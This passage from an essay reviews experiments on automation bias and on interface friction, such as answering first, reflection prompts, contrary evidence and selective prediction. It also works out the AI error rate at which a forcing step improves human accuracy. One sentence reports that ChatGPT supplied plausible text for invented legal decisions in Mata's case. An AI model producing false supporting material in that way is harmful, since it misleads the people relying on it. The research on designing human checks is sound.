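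In a further experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved correctly. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The researchers conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of thinking. "Strategic" may suggest more calculation than people actually do, and the researchers allow that the weighing may be subconscious. But the results, like Shaw and Nave's on pay and feedback, are evidence against the neurological claim. They also help the fast-thinking account explain why people start deliberate thinking in some cases but not others.

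The mazes were a favourable test because the drawn route always exposed the mistake. A chatbot can give plausible support for a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did when it supplied text for the invented decisions in Mata's case. A link to each decision in a legal database would have been more useful than an explanation, because a missing or mismatched page takes seconds to notice.

### Questions and contrary evidence

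Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that would interrupt people after the advice appears. The first, a reflection machine, would question users about their reasoning. The second would show them defeaters, a philosophical term for evidence that undermines a reason for believing something. In their lung nodule example, the reflection machine might ask the radiologist which features of the scan support the software's "benign" label. The second tool might display the nodule's irregular edges and the patient's smoking history next to that label.

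They offer these as proposals, and the results of related experiments are mixed. In a study without AI, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports that no version of a structured reflection exercise improved the students' final diagnoses, and that students tended to keep their first diagnosis. Skitka's "Verify" prompt also had no effect. A good question about a particular case might work better than a general instruction to think again, but neither will do much for someone who lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

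Bansal and colleagues tested contrary evidence more directly. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the best evidence against its own answer when it was less confident than usual. In a review it had called positive, for example, it might highlight the most negative sentence. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

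This may be because the AI was usually right even when it was less confident. In each set of 50 reviews, it was less confident about 25 and got 18 of those right. A person who became equally suspicious of all 25 would lose more right answers than they gained. Contrary evidence has to help people tell which answers are wrong, but an AI can also find arguments against right answers.

Participants were more likely to say that the AI had helped them when experts had written these two-sided explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the experts' explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The first group was not significantly more accurate, so users' approval is a poor guide to whether a design makes them check.

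*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites the meal experiment as showing that people rely less on AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. None of the three designs Buçinca and colleagues tested asked people to do that, so their result isn't evidence that such prompts reduce reliance.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose combining a forcing step with a calculation. In their untested prototype, a user first estimates how likely a hypothesis is, then sees the AI's suggestion and how reliable it is, and then the probability given by Bayes' rule. A slider shows how the result changes with the first estimate. With the diagnostic machine described earlier, a warning would raise a starting estimate of 1% to about 8%, and a starting estimate of 20% to 69%. The display would make the starting estimate hard to ignore, but it can't help a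 doctor whose starting estimate is badly wrong.

Most of these designs suit questions with a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes an interface that encourages people to reflect as they write with AI, and notes that earlier studies have mostly used multiple-choice decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph may have no answer of their own to record first, and the flaw in that paragraph may be a weak argument rather than a clear mistake.

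### What friction costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. Among doctors in the GPT-4 trial who followed the instructions, those who assessed each case before seeing the AI took 92 seconds longer per case than those who saw the AI first. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add about half an hour.

People may also learn to get past the step without thinking. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always do so, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers. Nobody in the other group broke the rules. These lapses happened even though the doctors were volunteers in a one-hour session with a researcher on hand. A busy doctor who uses the system every day might soon start typing "unsure" to unlock the advice.

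The habit account predicts that the benefit of a forcing step will fade with repeated use, because the step is one more check that rarely uncovers an error. The experiments were too short to test whether the benefit lasts over thousands of decisions. Participants in the meal study finished in about 15 minutes, and Yan's trainees judged 12 scenarios.

The remaining problem is that people also reject good advice. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their pathology experiment, because the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their first assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. The dermatologists described earlier, who also judged first, rarely accepted the AI's corrections. A step that strengthens attachment to a first answer could lead people like these to reject even more good advice.

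### The error rate at which forcing pays

Whether a forcing step improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. The earlier break-even rule for a single check compared the cost of checking with the errors it would catch, but a forcing step can also create errors. It raises the number of right decisions when

e × g > (1 − e) × l

where e is the AI's error rate, g is the gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong, and l is the loss in accuracy when the AI is right. The break-even error rate is l / (g + l).

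Suppose that without a forcing step, people decide correctly in 40% of cases when the AI is wrong and 90% when it is right, and that with the step, these figures become 60% and 85%. Accuracy rises by 20 points when the AI is wrong and falls by five when it is right, so the step breaks even at an AI error rate of 5 / 25, or 20%. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Right decisions without the step | Right decisions with the step | Change |
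|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 825 | −25 |
| 20% | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 30% | 750 | 775 | +25 |

When the AI is wrong, the step cuts people's bad decisions by a third. This holds even at an error rate of 10%, although at that rate the step does more harm than good overall.

The meal experiment gives almost the same break-even point. Forcing gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right, so it would help overall if the AI were wrong more than about 20% of the time. Yan's raw figures, a gain of 16.2 points and a loss of one, give a break-even error rate of only 6%, but if the true loss were 12 points, which is consistent with the data, the break-even rate would be above 40%. The loss on right advice matters a great deal when most advice is right, and these experiments measured it poorly. The calculation also assumes that people respond to forcing in the same way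 whatever the error rate, but they may think less carefully if the AI is almost always right.

Counting every mistake equally may be wrong as well. If accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate in the example falls from 20% to about 5%. A hospital might reasonably want a forcing step for a system that could miss a cancer, even if the step lowered overall accuracy. The time a forcing step takes is a reason against using it. At a 30% error rate, the step produces 25 more right decisions per 1,000 cases. If it takes a minute per case, each extra right decision requires 40 minutes of work.

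A designer can improve this balance by adding friction only where errors are likely, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews in each set, or 16%, which is below the example's 20% break-even rate. Seven of those errors were among the 25 reviews it was less confident about, an error rate of 28%. With the example's gains and losses, forcing people to think about all 50 reviews would reduce the number of right answers by about half an answer on average, while forcing them to think about only the 25 doubtful ones would increase it by about half an answer.

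The traffic lights that Qazi and colleagues tested also directed attention to doubtful recommendations. An AI can instead withhold its prediction in some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives, in which they missed a real problem. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

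Targeted friction, like the traffic lights, can also miss errors. The AI made the eighth error in each set of reviews with high confidence, so a targeted step would have missed it.
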